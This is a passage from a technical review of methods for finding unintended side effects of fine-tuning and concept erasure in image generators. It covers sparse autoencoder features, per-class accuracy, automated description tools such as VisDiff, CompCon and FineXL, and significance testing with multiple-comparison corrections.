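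Unstable features can still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that separate runs often recover the same small subspace but divide it into different features. Suppose a modification moves the average embedding by (1, 0). If one run learned the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one feature rises by 1. If another learned (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), two features rise by 0.71 each. The change is the same, but a ranking of single features would show one large change in the first run and two smaller ones in the second. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the embeddings, so it makes sense to look at those first.

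Matching directions is also not enough, because two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matched features on two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the encoder's calculations, separately removed its match from another run, and compared how each removal affected the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and number of features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

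Much of this can be predicted from how the two features behave at the layer where the autoencoder works. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of their activities across all the squares, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The mismatch between what the two features contribute is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

and Li's rule predicts a pass if it is at most 0.25. Two equally strong features with nearly identical directions ($c=0.98$) but different patterns of activity ($\rho=0.6$) have a mismatch of 0.82. Their average activities could also change quite differently after a modification. Anyone who reports that a feature rose should therefore train a second autoencoder and check that its match rose too.

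### DriftScope's feature counts

In *DriftScope*, Laria and colleagues applied the method of Bohacek and colleagues to modified generators, with the base model's images in place of the photographs. They took 10,000 prompts by real users and generated paired images for each. The drift score of feature $k$ is

$$\omega(k)=\sigma\bigl(\bar m_k-\bar b_k\bigr)$$

where $\bar m_k$ and $\bar b_k$ are the feature's average activities in the modified model's images and in the base model's images.

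As a control, they generated two sets of images with the base model, using the same prompts but different seeds. Nearly all the scores were close to 0.5. They also tested eleven ways of erasing nudity and six ways of teaching a generator about a particular dog. For most of the modified models, many features had scores near 0 or 1.

The control is strict because new seeds change an image more than a small modification usually does. Chance differences between seeds therefore cannot explain the extreme scores. But there was no placebo, such as fine-tuning on unrelated photographs, so the extreme features might be ones that shift after any fine-tuning. The paper shows that many features changed, but it presents the scores only as histograms and doesn't name the features at the extremes, so readers can't tell whether those were faces, fabrics or skies.

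The formula also ignores the pairing, so a feature's gains in some images can cancel out its losses in others.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated changes in one concept from general drift. They trained autoencoders on the base model's internal activity and applied them unchanged to the base and erased models, so that the same features described both. They then compared each feature's activity on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". For example, a feature's activity might be 2.5 for cats and 0.5 for dogs in the base model, and 1.5 and 1.0 after cats are erased. Its average falls only from 1.5 to 1.25, but the contrast between the two prompts falls from 2 to 0.5, so by their measure a quarter of the contrast persists.

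The same contrasts could be computed from embeddings of finished images. If training uses only the base model, something that only the modified model produces may have no feature of its own. DriftScope's autoencoder learned from photographs, so it could have the same gap for images that look unlike any photograph.

### Accuracy by class, with low FID and KID

A changed feature may be harmless, so Laria and colleagues also tested whether the modified models could still depict particular classes. They assigned each real test photograph to the nearest of the class prototypes described earlier. The photographs covered ten everyday classes (CIFAR-10), 102 kinds of flower and 101 kinds of food.

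Two methods of erasing nudity show the clearest contrast. SPM, which trains small add-on modules to suppress a concept, had an FID of 3.6 and a KID of 0.00002 relative to the base model. These scores indicate almost no change, but accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class fell by 18.9 points. EraseDiff had an FID of 321.6, and accuracy on its worst class fell by 91.9 points. Laria and colleagues conclude that FID and KID respond only when a model is nearly unusable, but a third method, MACE, had an FID of 60.8, which suggests that the metrics respond gradually.

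Chance probably exaggerates the drop of 18.9 points, since it is the largest of ten, and the paper includes no second set of base-model images to show how much accuracy varies between seeds. Accuracy for one class also depends on the images generated for the others. If an erasure leaves the generated cats unchanged but makes the dogs more catlike, some photographs of cats will be closer to the prototype for dogs, and accuracy will fall for cats. So the drop shows that the images of that class or of similar classes changed, but not necessarily that the model got worse at drawing that class.

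The paper describes its DreamBooth results inconsistently. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on flowers changed by −2.88 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.21. According to the table's caption, the standard deviation is the spread across models fine-tuned on different subjects, but the text cites it as evidence that most flower classes were unaffected and some were severely damaged.

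A large spread between fine-tuned models does not imply a large spread between classes. Suppose five of ten models gained 9 points on every kind of flower and the other five lost 15 on every kind. The average change would be −3 and the standard deviation 12, even though each model changed equally on every kind. If the caption is right, the choice of subject matters a great deal, and the table contains no evidence that DreamBooth damages some classes more than others.

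### The search for the most affected words

DriftScope itself is a program that looks for words whose images changed. It starts from a template such as "A photo of a [blank]" and uses a language model trained to fill in missing words. Diffusion models contain cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the emerging image draws on each word of the prompt. The program runs both generators on the same prompt and noise and computes

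$$D=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{\ell,\,s}\bigl\|M_{\ell,s}-B_{\ell,s}\bigr\|_1$$

where $B_{\ell,s}$ and $M_{\ell,s}$ are the base and the modified model's maps in layer $\ell$ for seed $s$, $S$ is the number of seeds, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. It then adjusts a few extra inputs to the language model so that the chosen word makes $D$ as large as possible. Like ProtoSim, it uses Gumbel-softmax to learn from a choice between separate options.

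Laria and colleagues ran the search 100 times for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. To save computing time, they ran only the first four denoising steps, which determine the broad layout. They also ran the search in reverse to find words with little drift. Finally, they generated 100 pairs of images for each word and compared them. In this table, a higher CLIP similarity or a lower LPIPS distance means that the pairs changed less:

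| Modification | CLIP, high-drift words | CLIP, low-drift words | LPIPS, high-drift words | LPIPS, low-drift words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ESD | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Scissorhands | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

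The search clearly works for SPM but hardly works for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5, as the word lists also suggest. After fine-tuning on a car, the high-drift list was girl, woman, man, child and boy, and the low-drift list was girl, man, boy, baby and woman. Four of the five words are on both lists. The lists also overlap for four of the other five subjects tested with this model. The program ranks words by how often the search returns them, so some may be listed simply because the language model tends to put them after "A photo of a". A comparison with random words would show whether the search does better than guessing, but the paper doesn't include one.

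Laria and colleagues also scored the images on quality and how well they matched their prompts. Images for high-drift words scored 0.69 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with version 2.1, while images for low-drift words scored 0.71 and 0.42. They interpret the gap for high-drift words as a sign that the newer model is more robust, but the gap is about the same for low-drift words, so it probably reflects how good the two models were to begin with.

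The paper's main claim about the high-drift words is that they reveal damage nobody would expect. After SPM erased nudity, these words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet", the first two of which are very close to the target. "Truck" and "bus" are more surprising after the erasure of "garbage", but the target may have been "garbage truck". The other erased objects, church, parachute and tench (a fish), are all classes in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that also contains "garbage truck". If so, "truck" and "bus" are the target's nearest neighbours. The paper's other example, "book" and "calendar" after the erasure of tench, comes from Scissorhands, which damaged the whole model so badly that Laria and colleagues advise caution about its words.

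SPM's other lists follow the same pattern. For church, the search found sermon, funeral and priest, and for Van Gogh it found painting, painter and Picasso. ESD's lists contain stranger words, such as wolf and reporter for church, but its high-drift and low-drift words differ much less in LPIPS. The unrelated words therefore come mainly from models where the search separates high-drift from low-drift words poorly.

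### Forgetting after customisation

In their 2024 customisation study, Laria and colleagues called such unintended changes *open-world forgetting*, because a generator has learned far too many things for anyone to test them all. They also reported the largest drop for a single class, which the DreamBooth figures in *DriftScope* don't include. Across the 102 kinds of flower, average accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.6% after DreamBooth, while accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 64 points.

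The 64-point drop, an average over ten customised models, may rest on only five photographs of one flower, chosen because it did worst of the 102 kinds. The published percentages fit a test with five photographs per class for flowers and food. For example, the base model's 71.09% on 101 kinds of food matches 359 correct out of 505. On CIFAR-10, where the percentages suggest about 50 photographs per class, the worst class lost 32 points. That figure is more reliable and still far larger than the average loss of 6 points. Some classes also improved.

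The study found that concepts close to the training subject drifted more than distant ones. It also tested how many ordinary pictures of the same class DreamBooth needs to limit forgetting. With none, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 63.2%. With 50 pictures it was 76.1%, and using 2,000 raised it only to 77.1%.

Laria and colleagues therefore changed what the model learns from those pictures. DreamBooth normally trains the model to predict the noise added to them. Their version, called drift correction, trains it to predict what the base model would have predicted. The average KID relative to the base model's images fell from 1.41 to 0.27, and the Color Drift Index fell from 0.56 to 0.30.

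They then showed 24 people sets of three images. The middle image came from the base model, and the two at the sides came from a customised model with and without the correction. Participants chose the corrected version as the closer match to the middle image 66% of the time. People can evidently see that one model drifted less than another, but they weren't asked what had changed, so the study doesn't test whether they could have named it.

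### Benchmarks with listed concepts

Benchmarks for concept erasure start from a list of things that should survive. *Erasing More Than Intended?* groups more than 100 concepts by their relation to the erased one. After each erasure, the researchers generated images of related concepts and used CLIP to check whether they showed the right thing. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

| Erased and tested concept | Before | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
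|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance (cat, tiger) | 85.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Similar artists (Van Gogh, Cézanne) | 69.0 | 49.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Same category (goldfish, koi) | 92.1 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 36.7 |
| Familiar pair (sun, moon) | 88.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

Another method, UCE, did much better, with 82.7% for concepts of similar appearance.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduced a larger benchmark. It combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", with four images generated for each. Before erasure, 92% of the images of concepts that should survive showed the right concept, as measured by CLIP. Afterwards, between 53% and 67% did, depending on the erasure method. Concepts closest to the target were affected most, and erasing a blue couch also left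 the models unable to draw a blue chair.

They also found that erasing an object makes its attributes more likely to appear on another object in the prompt, a change that a list of objects alone would not show. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw benches sometimes drew a wooden bird. For prompts of this kind, the second object took on the first object's attribute in 35% of the base model's images and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure.

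The measured damage depends heavily on the test. UCE lost about 2 points on concepts of similar appearance in one benchmark and 25 points in the other, which averages over all surviving concepts and uses more complex prompts. A good result for one target is also weak evidence about another. SPM barely changed FID when it erased nudity, but when the targets were objects, its accuracy was 53%, the lowest of the six methods Saha and colleagues tested.

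The text encoder may explain why erasing one concept also damages neighbouring ones. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found that donkeys and zebras looked visibly worse after horses were erased. It also estimated how much the text embeddings of different concepts overlap. It found overlap for nine of ten concepts in Stable Diffusion XL's CLIP encoder, but for none of five in the T5 encoder of FLUX, another generator. A list of neighbouring concepts written for one generator may therefore miss the concepts at risk in another.

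### Lists and discovery compared

The labelled benchmarks provide the stronger evidence of damage, because each concept has a name and an accuracy measured before and after the change. Accuracy consistently drops most for concepts near the target. The customisation study and SPM's high-drift words show the same pattern.

*Beyond Text Prompts* criticizes most benchmarks for testing little of what an erasure should preserve. The tests described here mostly involve objects and artists' styles, so a modification could darken the shadows under animals or remove the white areas from documents without affecting the results. Bohacek and colleagues found such features without starting from a list, and *DriftScope*'s histograms suggest that many features shift after fine-tuning or erasure.

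It is still unclear whether those shifts include serious damage that a list would have missed. For SPM and nudity, *DriftScope* reports a histogram of shifted features, a CIFAR-10 class that lost 18.9 points, and a list of high-drift words, but it doesn't compare them. One could find the image pairs in which the most shifted features changed, then check whether their prompts mention the damaged class or the high-drift words. Features that shifted in images unrelated to either would be the best candidates for damage that nobody had thought to list. A benchmark could then test whether the model had become worse at depicting those features, using new prompts and random features for comparison.

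## Asking language models to describe the difference

Sparse autoencoders and FINC don't name the features or groups they find. Other methods start with a language model, which takes images from both generators, or their captions, and proposes phrases such as "vibrant colors" that might describe the difference. An image encoder then scores all the images against each phrase to test whether the phrase fits one set better than the other.

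### VisDiff

Most of these methods build on VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. To find out what is more common in set A than in set B, it does the following:

1. Draw 20 random images from each set.
2. Caption each image with BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures.
3. Give the 40 captions to GPT-4 and ask for ten concepts that are more likely to be true of A.
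4. Repeat this twice with new random images and pool the proposals.
5. Use CLIP to score every image in both sets against each proposal.
6. Drop the proposals whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets, and rank the rest.

The score $v(x,y)$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of image $x$ and phrase $y$. One could rank phrases by the difference between the average scores of the two sets, but VisDiff did slightly better with a measure called AUROC:

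$$\mathrm{AUROC}(y)=P\bigl(v(x_A,y)>v(x_B,y)\bigr)$$

The AUROC is the probability that a random image from A matches the phrase better than a random image from B. A value of 0.5 means the phrase does not separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Suppose three images from A have similarities of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22 to "wet streets", and three from B have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19. The image from A scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

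To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues collected 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. They found 150 by searching the web for similar phrases, such as "SUVs on a road" and "sedans on a road". The other 37 consist of ordinary photographs and variants such as sketches or night scenes. GPT-4 gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and its grades correlated with people's at 0.80.

| Image sets | Top answer | Best of top five |
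|---|---|---|
| Easy (dogs or cats in a park) | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Medium (SUVs or sedans) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hard (salmon or tuna sushi) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Photographs and their variants | 0.78 | 0.96 |

These scores come from 2023 models, and the test was easier because nearly every image in a set showed the difference. On the hard pairs, using GPT-4's order instead of the CLIP ranking lowered the top answer's score from 0.61 to 0.54.

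### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff to compare images from Stable Diffusion 1-4 and 2-1. They changed the procedure to give GPT-4 each prompt along with captions of both models' images. GPT-4 proposed differences based on images for 1,634 prompts, and the researchers scored these proposals on images for 10,000 other prompts.

Version 2 made more images with "vibrant colors", with an AUROC of 0.72 on the first prompts and 0.70 on the new ones. It also made more "artworks placed on stands or in frames", with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.66.

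Because these findings are stated in words, the researchers could check them without CLIP. Average colour saturation on the new prompts was 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1. A program for detecting long, straight white lines found them in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's, which supports the finding about frames.

The saturation check is weaker evidence than it seems. On the first prompts the gap in saturation was half as large, yet the AUROC for "vibrant colors" was slightly higher, so CLIP must be responding to something besides saturation, perhaps contrast. The frames might also depend on the long list of things to avoid that both models received, which included "cropped" and "out of frame". The paper doesn't report whether the frames appear without this list.

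AUROC is also a poor measure for rare changes. If a share $s$ of the modified images gain an obvious attribute and nothing else changes, the AUROC is about $0.5+s/2$. When $s$ is 1%, the AUROC is about 0.505, but with 10,000 images per set, chance alone typically moves it by 0.004. Comparing paired images would remove much of this noise.

### The same method with newer models

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the approach with newer open-weight models. Its test sets show cars, pedestrians, traffic signs and other things found on roads. The top answer scored about 0.7 on photographs from the web and just under 0.6 on small crops from driving datasets, grouped by their human annotations.

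Captions no longer have a clear advantage over the images themselves. In 2023, Dunlap and colleagues had to combine 40 pictures into one grid to show them to a model, which lost detail. Current models accept many separate images, and Truetsch and colleagues got about the same accuracy with images as with captions. Someone comparing two generators can therefore skip captioning, a step that loses information.

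Truetsch and colleagues also tried leaving out the separate ranking. They gave a model 100 images from each set and asked it to find and rank the differences together. This was faster but usually less accurate. When they shuffled the images so that the two sets no longer differed, the model still named the original difference in 35% of cases. The researchers suspect that it recognised the two kinds of image within the mixture. Someone who compared a generator with an unmodified copy of itself might also get a convincing description of a difference that does not exist. Scoring the phrase on all the images prevents most such mistakes.

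None of the methods could reliably describe very rare differences. When the researchers mixed images from a third set into both sets, accuracy held until the added images made up about half of the total, then fell quickly.

However, a difference with a low AUROC can still be real. In a comparison of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, some of the top eight descriptions had an AUROC of only about 0.54, but the researchers found supporting evidence for all eight. Some of that evidence was indirect, such as Singapore's much warmer climate for "people wearing t-shirts".

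### What the captions leave out and what CLIP cannot see

VisDiff can miss a difference because no caption mentions it or because CLIP cannot detect it. Dunlap and colleagues found that BLIP-2's captions were too general to distinguish cupcakes with buttercream from those with fondant, so GPT-4 never proposed that difference. They also found that CLIP often gave low ranks to correct phrases about position, such as "a plant to the left of the couch".

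Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, show how much each problem can matter. They applied VisDiff to 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets and then replaced its general-purpose models with medical ones, one at a time:

| Captioning model | Ranking model | Correct answer anywhere in the list | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 29% | 2% |
| Medical | General | 78% | 10% |
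| Medical | Medical | 78% | 29% |

With better captions, the list of proposals usually included the right answer, but CLIP seldom ranked it first. Ranking with a medical model nearly tripled the share of correct top answers without adding any correct proposals. Further changes, including several rounds of proposals and a search for relevant parts of the image, raised that share to 47%.

X-rays are an extreme case, since general models are trained on few of them. But a modified generator can also produce changes that captions seldom describe, such as a slight tint or softer edges. If VisDiff returns nothing about texture, that is only weak evidence that the texture stayed the same.

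Richer descriptions help with the first problem. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the separate captions with a structured summary of each set and reports better answers in five of six cases where VisDiff had failed. Six chosen failures are too few to show how much the summaries would help in general.

Existing benchmarks may also hide the problem. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark includes no differences in position, size or image quality. *VDiff-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models identify differences between images, includes low-level changes as well as changes in objects and text. Models choose the right description from plausible alternatives, so the score does not depend on another language model's judgement.

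### CompCon and the prompts that trigger a difference

VisDiff describes how two sets of images differ overall, but a modification may change the images for only some prompts. CompCon, the method in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models*, looks for a visual attribute and a description of the prompts that trigger it. PromptSplit also considers the prompts, but the viewer must supply the description.

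CompCon starts by generating three images per prompt with each model. For a sample of 50 prompts, it places one model's images above the other's and asks GPT-4o what appears more in the top row. It then tests each proposed attribute $a$ on all the prompts, using the divergence score

$$z=\mathbf 1\bigl[s(a,I_1)>t\bigr]\times\mathbf 1\bigl[s(a,I_1)-s(a,I_2)>\delta\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the CLIP similarity between the attribute and an image, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two models' images. Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first condition requires the attribute to be present in the first model's image, and the second requires it to be clearly weaker in the other's.

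With $t=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, a pair of images whose similarities to "wet streets" are 0.27 and 0.19 gets a score of 1. Similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 give 0, because both images probably show wet streets. Similarities of 0.16 and 0.08 also give 0, because probably neither image does. The average score over all prompts is the share of prompts for which the models diverge.

CompCon then searches for a description of those prompts:

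1. Give GPT-4o 25 prompts that triggered the attribute and 25 that didn't, and ask what sets the first group apart.
2. Have it write 25 new prompts that fit this description but do not mention the attribute.
3. Generate images for the new prompts with both models and compute the divergence scores.
4. Add the new prompts to the pool and repeat.
5. Keep the description whose prompts triggered the attribute most often.

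The paper calls this an evolutionary search, because each round changes the description and tests the new version.

### Lonely cities and wet streets

The clearest example is a comparison of two text-to-image generators, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning. The starting prompts combined an art style, an adjective and a subject, as in "a painting of a sad cityscape". CompCon found that PixArt drew more wet streets. CompCon's early description of the prompts that caused this was vague, mentioning art styles and emotional adjectives, and only 8% of the new prompts written from it produced the difference. The final description mentioned bleakness, desolation and negative emotions in a city, and 52% of the prompts written from it produced the difference. One of them asked for a science-fiction picture of a disconsolate robot wandering an empty city.

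The paper summarises this as PixArt depicting loneliness with wet streets. The claim is easy to understand, and few people would have thought to test for this link. But the final description combines a mood with a place, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Comparing prompts for cheerful cities, lonely cities and lonely meadows would show whether the mood matters by itself.

The 52% figure is also imprecise. If it comes from one round of 25 prompts, it represents 13 prompts and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Because it is the best of several rounds, new prompts would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

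Another problem is that the new prompts can share something the description leaves out. In a search about objects with human emotions, many of the prompts were alliterative, such as "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook". GPT-4o had seen earlier prompts when it wrote them and may have copied their style. A fairer test would be to have someone write prompts from the description alone.

### Sixty planted differences

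CompCon's developers built a test set of 60 known differences to measure how often it finds the right answer. They generated both sets of images in each comparison with the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. For one difference, they wrote 50 prompts about anger or chaos and a second version of each that also mentioned flames. CompCon had to identify both the flames and the kind of prompt they appeared with. Each test also included 200 unrelated prompts for which only the random seeds differed between the two sets, so the planted difference affected a fifth of the prompts.

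A language model graded the answers, giving half a point for a partial match. This table shows the scores for the top answer:

| Method | Visual attribute | Description of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | – |
| Word frequencies | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Language model given all the captions at once | 0.08 | 0.03 |

CompCon's prompt descriptions scored 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five, so most of the benefit came from the first.

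Part of CompCon's lead over VisDiff may come from a stronger model, because CompCon showed the images to GPT-4o, while VisDiff relied on captions from the older LLaVA-1.5. CompCon still scored 0.56 when IDEFICS, a smaller open model, replaced GPT-4o for looking at the images. When a small open language model also replaced GPT-4o for the text, the attribute score fell to 0.39. The paper says that this version still beats the other methods, but VisDiff's attribute score is higher, at 0.47.

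The developers also tested the effect of mistakes by the vision-language model. For a quarter of the data, they asked it to propose attributes without showing it the images. The score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, because an attribute has to be proposed only once to reach the CLIP ranking. Random, made-up attributes reached a divergence score of at most 1%, compared with 15% for real ones.

These results show that CompCon tolerates random errors, but they are little evidence that it tolerates systematic ones. A model that never mentions film grain will miss it no matter how many batches it is given. CompCon also doesn't filter out some of CLIP's errors. CLIP counted some prompts as diverging when both models' images showed formal attire, and others when neither model's images showed glowing red eyes.

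CompCon's published comparisons are between separate generators. To compare a base model with its modified version, one could use paired images. The threshold $\delta$ might also need to be lower, since a light modification may rarely change a CLIP similarity by 0.05.

### FineXL

*Deciphering Personalization* (Wang and Gao, 2025) compares base models with fine-tuned copies. Its method, FineXL, describes the change with several words and scores each word, for example high for "vivid" and lower for "abstract".

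FineXL first computes the average change in the CLIP embeddings:

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[E(m_i)-E(b_i)\bigr]$$

where $m_i$ and $b_i$ are the modified and base images for prompt $t_i$, and $E$ is the encoder. A vision-language model looks at pairs of images and proposes words for what changed. To turn a word $C$ into a direction, FineXL adds it to the prompts and measures how their text embeddings change:

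$$f(C)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[E(t_i\text{ with }C)-E(t_i)\bigr]$$

It drops words that point in nearly the same direction as one already chosen, such as "vibrant" after "vivid". Then it looks for the scores $w_j$ that bring $\sum_j w_j f(C_j)$ closest to $V$, and adds words until the difference between the two is less than a fifth as long as $V$.

The scores for the less important words should be treated with caution. Wang and Gao compared the text direction of a concept with the change in images when a strong generator depicted it, and found a cosine similarity of 0.72. Even if a model changed in only one way, the correct word alone would therefore leave a remainder 69% as long as $V$, since $\sqrt{1-0.72^2}\approx0.69$. Other words have to make up for this mismatch between text and images. On one set of test images, FineXL needed 33 words to reach its limit, and many of them may not correspond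 to real changes.

Because $V$ is an average, it can hide changes that affect few prompts or go in opposite directions, as FID and average feature counts can.

### How well FineXL's scores hold up

In one test, Wang and Gao fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a style for ten different lengths of time, and each method had to rank the ten copies by how strongly the style showed. The table gives the average error in rank:

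| Training images | FineXL | VisDiff | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic styles | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Style transfer | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Paintings | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Random ranking would give an average error of 3.3. The reported 56% improvement holds only for the synthetic styles. The improvement over the best alternative was 24% for style transfer and 36% for paintings.

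The test also favours FineXL because FineXL produces numbers, while GPT-4o had to turn VisDiff's sentences into scores. That is hard if a sentence just says "a cartoon style". Ranking the copies doesn't require words, so the length of $V$ might have ranked them just as well, but Wang and Gao did not include such a simple change score.

A second test mixed two styles in different proportions and measured how often each method identified the mixture a model had learned. FineXL was right 94.4% of the time on synthetic styles, compared with 77.8% for VisDiff. On style transfer the figures were 94.4% and 88.9%, and on paintings 88.8% and 83.3%. These percentages are consistent with 18 cases per set, which would make FineXL's lead just one case on style transfer and one on paintings.

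Like VisDiff, FineXL found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes more vibrant and contrasting colours than version 1-4. Both methods use CLIP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the separate measurement of saturation.

### Finding the images before the words

VisDiff's random sampling is a poor way to find rare changes. If 5% of the images contain a new attribute, a sample of 20 will contain one such image on average, and a language model prompted for general differences can easily omit it. If only 1% contain the attribute, there is a 55% chance that it will not appear in any of the 60 images in three samples.

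Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, therefore look for the distinctive images or features first and name them afterwards. One version of their method trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart from their CLIP embeddings. For sets of equal size, its output estimates

$$\log\frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)}$$

which is high for an embedding $h$ that is much more common in A than in B. The program captions only the ten most distinctive images from each set and asks a language model to compare them. Another version compares the activity of sparse autoencoder features and labels each feature with the closest of 20,000 common English words.

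They tested both on photographs that shared a main subject. One set might include some dogs with surfboards and the other some dogs with motorcycles, among many ordinary pictures of dogs. The distinctive images made up between about 5% and 50% of a set. The score was the similarity in meaning between the answer and the correct label:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| Distinctive images, then captions | 0.47 |
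| Autoencoder features, then words | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.68 |

VisDiff generally did worse as the difference got rarer, while the new methods showed no clear decline. VisDiff and the captioning version both use BLIP-2 captions and a language model, so the comparison between them is the most informative. It suggests that much of VisDiff's poor performance came from which images it used.

Naming the difference remains difficult even after the images have been found. The autoencoder version labelled one difference "pasture" when the correct answer was "horse", which is reasonable but inexact. On ImageNet it gave "armor" for "protective cover". The tests also involved objects, which are easier to name than changes in style or composition. Flora and colleagues call such changes an open challenge. The captioning version has another weakness when the generator is only lightly modified, because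 it always returns ten images from each side, even if the two sets do not differ.

VisDiff misses any change that no caption mentions, without any indication in its results, whereas a group of images found by FINC can still be examined even if nobody can name it. Wang and Gao mention a model fine-tuned to produce more motion blur. They argue that a method based on visual features can pick out the blurred images, but that viewers may not realise blur is what the images have in common. The phrase "more motion blur" would tell them, if a language model proposed it.

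For a modified generator, it therefore makes sense to combine the approaches. FINC or PromptSplit can select the images, and a vision-language model can compare them with their counterparts from the base model and propose several phrases. Scoring the phrases on new pairs, preferably with both CLIP and a direct measurement such as saturation or sharpness, would show which ones describe the change. If none of them does, the selected images are still worth examining more closely.

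## Testing whether a discovered group is real

Clustering produces groups even if the modification changed nothing, and some of those groups will contain more of the modified model's images by chance. A group is statistically significant if the difference between how often the modified model and the base model make its images is larger than chance would normally produce. A group can also be significant because its image pairs have unusually high change scores.

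Suppose a comparison uses 200 prototypes, and one of them appears in 300 of 10,000 base images and 360 of 10,000 modified images.

### P-values and multiple testing

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual steps. The researcher chooses a significance level, often 0.05, and computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the sets. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if both sets have the same source. If the p-value is below the significance level, the researcher concludes that the sources differ. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

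If the two sets of images are independent, the formula for $z$ from the prototype table gives 2.4, and p is about 0.018. That would be good evidence for a single prototype chosen in advance, but there are 200 prototypes. Even if the modification changed nothing, three or four of them would have a p-value this low on average. If the prototypes vary independently, the chance of at least one p-value this low is about 97%.

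The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all 200 prototypes at 5% or less. The prototype's p-value of 0.018 is far above this threshold, so it does not pass.

### What pairing adds

Now suppose the images are paired. In 160 pairs only the modified image contains the prototype, and in 100 pairs only the base image does. In another 200 pairs both do, so the totals are still 300 and 360. McNemar's test, a standard test for before-and-after data, uses only the 260 pairs that switched. If the modification had no systematic effect on this group, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is

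$$\frac{(160-100)^2}{160+100}\approx 13.8$$

and p is about 0.0002, which passes the threshold of 0.00025, though only narrowly.

If the images in each pair were unrelated, about 350 pairs would have the prototype only in the modified image and about 290 only in the base image. A surplus of 60 is much less likely to occur by chance when 260 pairs have the prototype in only one image than when 640 do.

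### Permutation tests

McNemar's test has a simple formula, but many statistics don't. A permutation test estimates the effect of chance by shuffling. The program pools the images, reassigns the labels "base" and "modified" at random, and recomputes the statistic. After $R$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{r: T^{(r)}\ge T\}}{R+1}$$

where $T$ is the real statistic and $T^{(r)}$ is the statistic after shuffle $r$. For paired images, the program should instead swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Shuffling all the labels freely would ignore the pairing and give a p-value of about 0.018 again.

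The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 shuffles it can't fall below 0.001, so no prototype could pass a threshold of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 shuffles. *SlopeGuard* (2026) used 9,999 shuffles to compare 1,000 images from each of several generators with 1,000 real images. For one generator, ADM, the p-value was 0.0001, the lowest possible, and Holm's correction for multiple tests raised it to 0.0017. Holm's correction compares the lowest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold and the others with gradually looser ones. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.

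Change scores are almost always above zero, so a group's average is evidence of a real group only if it is higher than a placebo modification would produce, or higher than in random groups of the same size.

### Images from the same prompt

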